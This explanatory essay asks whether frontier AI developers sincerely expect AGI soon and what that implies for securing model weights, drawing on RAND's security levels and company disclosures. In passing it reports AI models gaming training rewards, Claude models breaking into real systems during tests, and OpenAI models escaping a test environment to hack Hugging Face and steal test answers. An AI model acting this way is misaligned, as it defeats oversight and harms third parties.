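# Do frontier AI developers believe AGI is near, and what would that belief require of their security?

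## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Some of their leaders say that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a few years away or already arriving. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI's effect to be ten times that of the industrial revolution and to come ten times as fast, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (*从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, 2026).

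A company that expects AGI soon has reason to think foreign governments will try to steal its models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists "well-resourced state actors" among the attackers for whom such models are a valuable target. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic can keep out criminals but not states, according to two people cited by the *Financial Times* on 4 December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays their account.

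Judging the companies' sincerity from that gap involves three separate questions: whether the developers believe their forecasts, what that belief would require them to do about security, and whether they are doing it. "Belief" here means what the executives who direct the money expect, and how confidently, because a company has no beliefs apart from those of the people who run it.

Weak security alone is little evidence of what a company believes about AGI. A company that sincerely believes AGI is near may be unable to stop a state from stealing its models, may fear that tighter security would put it behind a less careful rival, or may think theft is not the worst danger it faces. Strong security would also be little evidence, since a model that was expensive to train is worth protecting whether or not it leads to AGI.

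### What the developers forecast

Anthropic gives the nearest date. In the 19 October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, it calls it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its systems could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Such fields include energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. An earlier entry in the same document, from May 2026, mentions "the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed".

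In the main statement, "plausible" is well short of "likely", and the "or" means the forecast would also come true in a much weaker form, if people still ran the research but AI made them a good deal faster. Even so, early 2027 is close, and it comes some months before 1 July 2027, Anthropic's target date for a broad hardening of its own systems.

OpenAI has published a target rather than a probability. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 6 September, reports "strong progress" toward the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company means a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems behave as their makers intend). Fortune (2026) adds that such a system could set its own research questions.

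OpenAI says it has already built a more modest system, a "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern still falls well short of the researcher. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of their own, but people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. People had also intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

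Hassabis gives a timeline for AGI itself, and it has shortened. In April 2026 he thought AGI very likely within five years. In May he told Axios it could come in four years or even sooner (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). In June he said three to five years, and in October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three. Taken literally, the far end of his range moved from spring 2031 to autumn 2029 in six months.

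### How far the definitions differ

These are forecasts of different things. Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, according to 澎湃新闻. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports the same forecast but describes human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Both are journalists' paraphrases, and the difference between "all" and "a broad range" could amount to years if a few abilities are especially hard to achieve.

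OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, uses the term AGI far more loosely. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its executives said this could be the moment when AI equals human capabilities (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Brockman told journalists it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

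A journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it once did under an agreement with Microsoft, and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the exchange from the technology site *The New Stack*.

Three days after that briefing, OpenAI estimated that its automated researcher was about eighteen months away. So in Brockman's usage, the AGI era had begun before AI could do the job of an OpenAI researcher. That is impossible under Hassabis's definition, because research is one of the things human minds do.

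Anthropic avoids the problem in its roadmap by not using the word "AGI". This approach is more useful for security, because a government would want a model that speeds up weapons research whatever anyone calls it. The term "transformative AI" also avoids the problem. It means AI whose effects on the economy, science or the balance of power would rival those of the industrial revolution, whether or not it counts as AGI. The statements from Anthropic and OpenAI that give dates concern automated research, which could be transformative in this sense and still fail Hassabis's test.

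### Weights and algorithmic secrets

The most obvious target for a thief is the model's weights. A trained model has a structure, called its architecture, and a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted until the model performs well.

Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated the cost of use at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments a language model processes. Someone who steals the weights needs only enough chips to run them and knowledge of the architecture, which they may be able to infer from the structure of the file.

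Most of a developer's safeguards are not in the file that holds the model's weights, so a thief who copies the weights to another data centre can run the model without them. A customer who uses the model through the developer's service sends requests to the developer's servers, where separate programs can screen requests and answers, for instance for help with biological weapons. Staff can also look for suspicious patterns across many accounts, and the company can cut a user off.

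A copy of the weights keeps one safeguard, the model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests, but whoever holds the copy can weaken that tendency with further training. The developer cannot recall the copy. According to RAND in 2024, at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly.

Exfiltration is the unauthorised removal of weights or other secrets. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs to gain some of the same ability without taking the weights.

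Algorithmic secrets are a developer's unpublished methods for training and running models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains why these are harder to guard than model weights. Weights take up terabytes and can sit on a few closely watched servers, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file. A method may take only a few sentences to describe. It exists in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and many staff need to know it to do their jobs.

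Experts at RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. They worried most about employees whom a foreign intelligence service bribes, blackmails or plants, and employees who talk too much at a conference.

Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterward, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. These gains can be large. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, or close to a threefold improvement each year.

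If the developers' forecasts are right, though, this distinction becomes less clear. A model that could do the work of a research team could also develop new methods, so a thief who took its weights would gain some of that ability.

### RAND's five security levels

The scale used to rate OpenAI and Anthropic also comes from RAND's 2024 study. It has five security levels, SL1 to SL5. RAND defines each level by the class of attacker that a system at that level could probably stop, and describes each class by the people, time and money it can put into a single operation.

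| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | People and time | Budget per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making mass untargeted attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
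| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 people from varied professions, a year, with state infrastructure | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The SL3 group includes insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher, who have far less than a million dollars to spend but already have access to the systems. RAND grouped them with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment.

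The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for this dispute. RAND estimates that a top cyber power can run SL4 operations more than a hundred times a year, so a company that stops at SL3 is exposed to attacks such a state can carry out routinely. The billion-dollar operations at the top of the scale are much rarer, and RAND is more cautious about whether they can be stopped. It says systems at the lower levels can "likely" stop their attackers, but an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of these operations. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5.

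Each level demands more of a company. SL1 mostly requires using standard commercial security products properly. At SL2 the company keeps its weights only on servers and has outsiders test its defences. At SL3 it must reduce the number of people and programs that can touch the weights, and put two independent layers of protection around them. At SL4 it can no longer trust software alone at the critical points and must build limits into the hardware. At SL5 it must keep the weights behind eight independent layers of protection and, except in production use, on a completely isolated network.

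RAND built the scale from interviews with about thirty experts in government, the security industry and AI companies. Its researchers listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, estimated how feasible each was for each class of attacker, and generally assigned a defence to the lowest level at which the matching attack became feasible. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about what would stop the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. A rating on this scale is an informed judgement, not a measurement, of which attackers would probably fail to get the weights, and RAND did not intend the levels as a standard for certifying companies.

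The scale also does not determine which level a company needs, as RAND states explicitly. That depends on what the model can do and who would want it, so the forecasts matter. A developer that expects to sell a better office assistant can reasonably plan for criminals and industrial spies. If it expects its next models to automate weapons research or AI research, it has to consider that a government might devote a thousand people and a billion dollars to stealing one of them.

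### Four positions

Some observers think the developers believe their forecasts and are acting on them. Others see talk of AGI mainly as a way to win customers, investors and political influence. A third group accepts that the belief is sincere but faults the companies for not securing their models accordingly. Others argue that preventing model theft should not come first, even if AGI is near.

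## The case that developers believe it and act on it

The case that developers sincerely believe AGI is near relies more on records in which they had reason to be truthful, and on decisions that cost them money, than on their interviews. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, fell out with the other founders and later sued. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, he argued that Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "stole a charity" by exploiting his early support. A jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in spring 2026. The lawsuit made public private emails and entries from Brockman's diary, according to techyes (2026).

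On 25 May 2015, before OpenAI was founded, Altman emailed Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, wrote to the other founders that OpenAI should share less of its science as it came closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything made sense for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

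In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that they wanted to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and objected to a plan that could have given him sole control of AGI. In the same message they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

OpenAI had no product to sell when its founders wrote these emails, and they were arguing privately with one another. They clearly expected someone to build AGI and thought it mattered a great deal who built it. But the emails also show that the founders thought about how openness looked to recruits, and that two of them doubted a third. The emails are weaker evidence about present beliefs, because Musk and Sutskever have left OpenAI, and someone who believed in 2015 that AGI would come eventually may not believe today that it will come by 2029.

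The testimony should be read with more caution because the witnesses had a stake in the result. Musk told the court that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, and that "there was no counterbalance". He recalled a plan under which any profit-making arm of OpenAI would have capped profits and would cease to exist once AGI was "figured out", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If he remembered correctly, the founders expected AGI firmly enough to plan their finances around it. But Musk owns a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI argued that he sued to help xAI, as PBS reported.

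Brockman testified that in autumn 2017 the founders held "intense" discussions about how to raise more money for developing AGI. One idea was to create a for-profit company. Local News Matters reported that Musk's lawyer repeatedly brought up the $30 billion fortune Brockman has since made. Given that fortune, his conduct since 2017 is consistent with either a belief in AGI or a desire for money. But the fortune does not show that he was insincere in 2017, because someone who expected AGI would also have expected a stake in it to be valuable.

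### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has made statements about advanced AI in a document for which it is legally liable. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, contains the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. US law lets investors sue over material falsehoods and omissions in such a document. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that even an opinion can count as a false statement if the company does not hold it.

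Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that this concern exists "within our organization" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warns that a catastrophe involving AI could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. Anthropic says that because its models now contribute to its research, AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

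These warnings are weaker evidence than the legal penalty might suggest. Shareholders sue companies that hide dangers but have little reason to sue those that warn too much, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. The wording is also careful, since a concern can exist within the organisation without its management sharing it. The length of the risk section is no better as evidence. A chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600, but the second-longest, from a quantum computing company, was 50,400.

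Observers disagree about whether Anthropic was playing the danger up or down. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is in some ways the company's main selling point, since it courts business customers by stressing safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats controlling AI as a routine problem, and makes Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, Anthropic played down the fear of catastrophe to investors, which makes it less likely that it invented the fear to impress them.

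The prospectus's description of the business itself is more revealing. On Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. He reports that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Anthropic's early-2027 forecast is also about automated research. An optimistic claim like this also carries more legal risk than a warning, because investors sue companies that exaggerate their prospects.

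Anthropic's leaders have also accepted limits on their own control. The company's charter requires it to weigh shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect and remove a majority of the board. But a company controlled by the seven founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on other matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

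There is no comparable text for OpenAI, which has also filed for a share sale, but confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

### What the spending on computing power risks

The largest sums are for chips and data centres. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion, but that figure covers only future leases of computing and infrastructure.

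Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $750 billion is eleven years of revenue. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, but Anthropic's customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. If Anthropic misses certain obligations, that could trigger defaults on others, and it could lose access to the computers it needs. A company that privately expected AI progress to stall would be foolish to sign such contracts.

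But Anthropic could make these commitments without expecting AGI. Its third-quarter revenue was more than twelve times that of a year earlier. If revenue doubled once more and then stayed flat, the commitments would equal about five and a half years of revenue. Managers who expected only very useful office and programming software might accept that. Much of the money has also been promised but not yet spent. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. The spending shows that Anthropic expects demand for AI to keep growing fast, but not whether it expects AGI.

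### Models withheld from sale

Anthropic first held back a model in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees and a working chatbot called Claude. Some staff feared that releasing it would push other companies to rush out their own chatbots with less testing, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried enough about this to wait. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. By waiting, Anthropic had given up the chance to be first in what became an enormous market, as Singh recounts in *Anthropic*.

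Anthropic could not have done this for publicity, because hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of it. The decision is therefore better evidence of belief than anything the company has withheld since. It supports the claim that Anthropic believed a race would be dangerous, a belief that is related to a forecast of AGI but does not depend on any particular date. The story has also since become useful to the company, and by November 2026 the founders were telling investors they would make the same decision again.

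In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* describes how the company used the model with partners to find and fix such flaws instead of selling it widely. Anthropic therefore gave up whatever revenue the model would have earned from the public.

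A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful it is. Holding Mythos back did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. Within months it had overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up, at close to $1 trillion. Anthropic may also have lacked the computers to serve a large model to everyone, since it admits in its prospectus that it had underestimated its computing needs. It justified holding Mythos back by the danger of hacking, and a company could believe that a model is a formidable hacking tool without believing that AGI is close.

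"Model 2" is even weaker evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). Its staff were using Model 2 "heavily" for programming, work by AI agents and generating data.

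A company that expects AI to speed up AI research gains an advantage by keeping its best model for its own researchers. Model 2 therefore fits a sincere belief in automated research quite well, but as a competitive move rather than a sacrifice for safety.

### Training paused and staff moved

A developer that halts work loses time that its rivals can use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's interruptions of work in 2026, several of which affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts practice tasks and earns rewards for success.

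In February the company threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its practice tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system that manages them, and flagged more than a tenth of the tasks as faulty. In July it learned that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It then paused such tests on unreleased models and, for several weeks, stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on them. Some of that training was still on hold at the end of August.

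These pauses covered only parts of the work, and Anthropic kept developing models. They also had ordinary commercial reasons. A model that learns to cheat on practice tasks will cheat on customers' tasks too, and any software company would fix that. The pause after the break-ins followed an embarrassment that Anthropic had to answer for.

In early April, Anthropic judged that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old work, and most had done so by early summer.

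This is what a company would do if it took its own forecasts seriously, and it meant giving up new products at a time of fierce competition. But it was temporary, and the only account of it is Anthropic's own. If the *Financial Times*' sources are right, it also did not make Anthropic secure against attacks by states.

OpenAI has also paused training. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported.

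Giving up a finished model is a real loss for a company competing on monthly releases, but this loss was brief because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. A model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions would also have been a poor product, so OpenAI had reason to hold it back whatever it thought about AGI.

Anthropic also put sales at risk by refusing to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo buying its products. The refusal shows that Anthropic's leaders will risk business for a principle, which makes it easier to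 believe them on other subjects. But it had little to do with their forecasts, since someone can object to autonomous weapons without expecting AGI at all.

### Why people who fear AI build it

Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Some of his staff at Anthropic hold similar views. When one researcher quit, warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives", a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 per cent, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. These estimates strike many people as insincere, because they assume that anyone who believed them would stop building AI.

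The developers' answer starts from the premise, in Altman's 2015 email, that if one company stops, others will build the technology anyway. A careful company that drops out would therefore delay AI only a little and would leave it to people who worry less. If it stays at the front, it can study the most capable models and show that safeguards are compatible with commercial success, which puts pressure on rivals to adopt them. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "a race to the top on safety" in a statement to Nolan for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. Staying at the front is enormously expensive, so on this view a company that fears AI must also sell it and raise money from investors.

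Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, but the race began within months anyway, which gives the argument some support. Anthropic now declines to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that any slowing of frontier development has to apply across the industry.

Distrust of existing AI developers has repeatedly led people to start new ones. Musk and Altman set up OpenAI to be safer than Google, according to evidence in the trial. In 2021 seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, though Nolan's sources say personal conflicts played a part. Musk launched xAI in 2023. Each new company gives the others another reason to hurry, and the claim that others will build AGI anyway is partly true because so many people have acted on it.

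Some people who share the fear have concluded that Anthropic is making things worse. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September over safety, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The protesters wanted a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI without human direction. McQue (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* that the listing has increased the worry, because critics expect shareholders to test the company's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success.

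If competition prevents a careful company from slowing down, that company should want rules that bind every company at once. Anthropic has called for a verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development "as soon as possible", and for governments to have the power to block dangerous models, with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. Calling for such rules requires little of Anthropic until a legislature agrees, and the rules would also hold back its rivals. They would cover only companies with more than $500 million in revenue from AI or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development, so the proposal does not fit well with the common suspicion that large companies favour regulation because small ones cannot afford to comply.

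Developers who argue that careful groups should stay at the frontier are also committed to strong security, because a careful developer's lead is worth having only while less careful groups do not have the same model. If a foreign government can copy the weights, training the model brings forward the outcome the developer hoped to prevent.

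## The case that talk of AGI serves sales, funding and influence

Sceptics argue that talk of AGI brings companies customers, investment and political attention, whether or not their executives believe it. This would explain why the companies keep building what they say they fear. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make this argument in *The AI Con* (2025). They call AI "a con" in which a few companies get rich from other people's creative work, data and labour. They regard "AI" as a marketing term that lumps together unrelated kinds of automation.

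### How a warning can advertise a product

Bender told KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that predictions of doom are another kind of hype, because they make the product sound extremely powerful. Those who expect AI to solve every problem and those who expect it to kill everyone agree that it is imminent and inevitable, which is enough to interest an investor. Hanna added that hype depends on the fear of missing out, as when a manager buys AI tools because competitors might get ahead.

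Bender also objects to excusing a product's current faults by pointing to a future version, which she calls "citations to the future". She says nobody talks about cars this way, and that a buyer doesn't accept 35 miles to the gallon just because a future model will get 50.

In their book, Bender and Hanna recount how Geoffrey Hinton and two students, one of them Sutskever, auctioned a company that had no product in December 2012. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million and sold to Google. The story supports their case less than they suggest. The bidders were paying for the people behind a paper on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks, and today's language models descend from that work.

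Talk of doom also reaches legislators. At a US Senate forum in late 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe for humanity. The guests included Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's head of preparedness, Aleksander Mądry. Estimates ranged from zero to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna consider such figures a fantasy that lets powerful people imagine themselves as heroes while ignoring those whom automated systems already harm. One of their examples is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his daughters after facial recognition software wrongly matched his photograph to a thief's.

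Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, identifies two more groups that gain from talk of AGI. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he argues that safety rules help established AI companies by burdening new competitors. He adds that defence contractors and military procurement offices can justify expensive weapons by citing the prospect of China or Russia reaching superintelligence first.

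The evidence on regulation is mixed. Anthropic's proposed rules would exempt smaller developers, as the previous section described. But the company has also lobbied for restrictions on open models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI has reportedly lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models, although it also signed a letter defending open models in July 2026, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Amodei denies wanting to ban open models as a category. Limits on them could protect the public, but would also protect Anthropic's sales, because open models compete with its paid service.

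In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" to fault criticism that accepts a company's boasts and presents them as dangers. Belshaw credits him with the term in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. According to Horning in *The postman always rings twice*, Vinsel attributes much of this criticism to the research funding available for studying speculative risks. Horning also writes that people have applied the word to fears of a rogue AGI since OpenAI's rise.

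If Vinsel is right, alarm among academics and journalists does little to corroborate a company's own alarm, because they may just be repeating its claims. His argument applies less to outsiders who have tested the models themselves.

### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

The sceptics' best-known evidence is OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement's later history.

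OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That was too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial test, according to documents reported on by The Information in December 2024. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* points out that OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

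OpenAI had promised the public an AGI that would benefit all of humanity, but it agreed in private to measure AGI by investors' returns. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI uses the word with a fixed meaning, but much weaker evidence that it didn't expect AGI. Microsoft stood to lose its rights when AGI arrived, so it needed a test that OpenAI couldn't pass just by announcing it had built AGI. A sum of money is also easier to agree on than a level of intelligence.

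In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Six months later they dropped that requirement. Under an agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but other companies can now license them too. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Brockman said much the same in September.

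The cancellation may be better evidence of OpenAI's beliefs about AGI than the profit figure. The new wording implies that AGI would previously have ended the payments. If so, and if OpenAI was sure of reaching AGI by 2028, it gave up as much as two years of savings. But it got a limit on what it owes and the immediate right to sell through any cloud provider. OpenAI could sensibly have made that trade if it expected AGI but doubted that a panel would agree it had arrived.

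### Loose language and a video app

OpenAI's leaders have also described AGI in ways that are hard to reconcile. Altman has written, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. But Windows Central's *A leaked document suggests OpenAI will hit AGI* reports that an OpenAI executive said the AGI milestone would pass quickly, with surprisingly little effect on society.

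Both could be true if the effects come years after the milestone. Still, the vagueness of "AGI" is convenient, because nobody could show that OpenAI was wrong to announce an "AGI era" in September.

Some of the companies' products seem odd if AGI is close. In autumn 2025 OpenAI launched Sora, a social app filled with ten-second AI-generated videos. Users made clips of SpongeBob cooking drugs and of Altman grilling Pikachu. The videos required a lot of expensive computing power, and Altman admitted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to make money from them. Meta had launched a similar app, Vibes, shortly before.

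OpenAI's Sora app had no plan for profit, so it is hard to justify with developers' argument that they must sell products to pay for research. If computing power limits progress toward AGI, joke videos are a strange use of it. OpenAI may have been trying to win users it could charge later, as consumer technology companies often do. Sora is some evidence that at least part of OpenAI was planning for an ordinary future in consumer software, though a company that large can plan for more than one future.

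### Selling defence against AI

On 27 August 2026 more than 100 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter on cybersecurity. They warned that little time remained to strengthen defences before attacks using AI became more widespread and complex. They argued that during this "defenders' window", AI could help defenders find and fix flaws that had built up over years.

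Otto (2026) reports in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense* that the signatories asked every organisation to make security an immediate priority for its leaders. They also asked governments to pay to protect essential services that lack staff or money, and asked AI developers to provide access to models, funding and training.

Many of the signatories sell what the letter recommends. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are security companies, and the AI developers were moving into the same business. A week after the letter, on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Brockman led a separate session on the model's uses in cybersecurity. Altman was soon pitching AI defences to electricity companies.

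Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) explain in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar* that the timing mattered because OpenAI and Anthropic needed to keep their revenue growing very fast before they sold shares to the public, and some of their largest customers had begun to watch costs. Uber, for example, had spent its annual AI budget within months, and then cut its cost per thousand model requests by almost 34 per cent from the peak. Dotan and colleagues also cite a report that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, the model it withheld from general release, had led to a rush for AI security tools. In that instance a warning about a model helped create a market, much as Bender and Hanna would predict.

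But the warning may also have been correct. Erik Bernhardsson, co-founder of the computing company Modal, said that a hacker could now exploit a vulnerable system within hours, and that his company was using AI in place of some of its expensive security consultants. Mastercard, Visa and Capital One also signed the letter, and they have far more to lose from cyberattacks than to gain from selling protection. The letter also did not rely on a forecast of AGI.

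The marketing explanation is least convincing for an incident in July 2026. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Some people on social media called this a publicity stunt. Platformer's columnist, who discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, found the idea ridiculous because OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days, and ended up with law enforcement involved.

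The columnist takes the suggestion that OpenAI could present a security failure as proof of how capable its models are more seriously. But any benefit would have to outweigh the damage of appearing unable to control them. A company can also use an embarrassment it did not plan. Dotan and colleagues say OpenAI's alarm may have been genuine, but note that public panic is good for sales of cyber defence.

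### Lying, indifference and convenient belief

The critics accuse the developers of different faults. An executive who thinks AGI is far off but tells investors it is near is lying. Lindsay instead suspects what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", which means trying to persuade people without caring whether what you say is true. Or an executive may sincerely expect AGI soon, but partly because the belief is profitable, which makes the evidence for it seem stronger than it is.

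Bender and Hanna use the language of lying, writing of "con men" and calling talk of p(doom) "a ruse". But they concede that sellers sometimes seem to believe their own marketing, and say that what really matters is that "they can sell it that way". Their argument is about what the talk achieves, so it would hold even if every executive were sincere. That is enough for a book meant to protect the public from hype, but it doesn't establish what the executives believe.

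Lindsay spreads the blame more widely, among arrogant technologists who tell the story of superintelligence, "grifters" who amplify it for profit, and ignorance about how knowledge and politics work. In his account, the technologists may well believe what they say. Vinsel accuses critics outside the companies of being credulous, which is different from being insincere.

These faults would leave different evidence. If executives were lying, their private messages should contradict their public forecasts. Emails released in the Musk lawsuit show that OpenAI's founders also expected AGI in private, but they are about a decade old. Someone indifferent to the truth would let the meaning of "AGI" change with the audience. OpenAI has come close to doing this. It tied the word to $100 billion of profit in a contract and later, at a product launch, used it for an era that had already begun.

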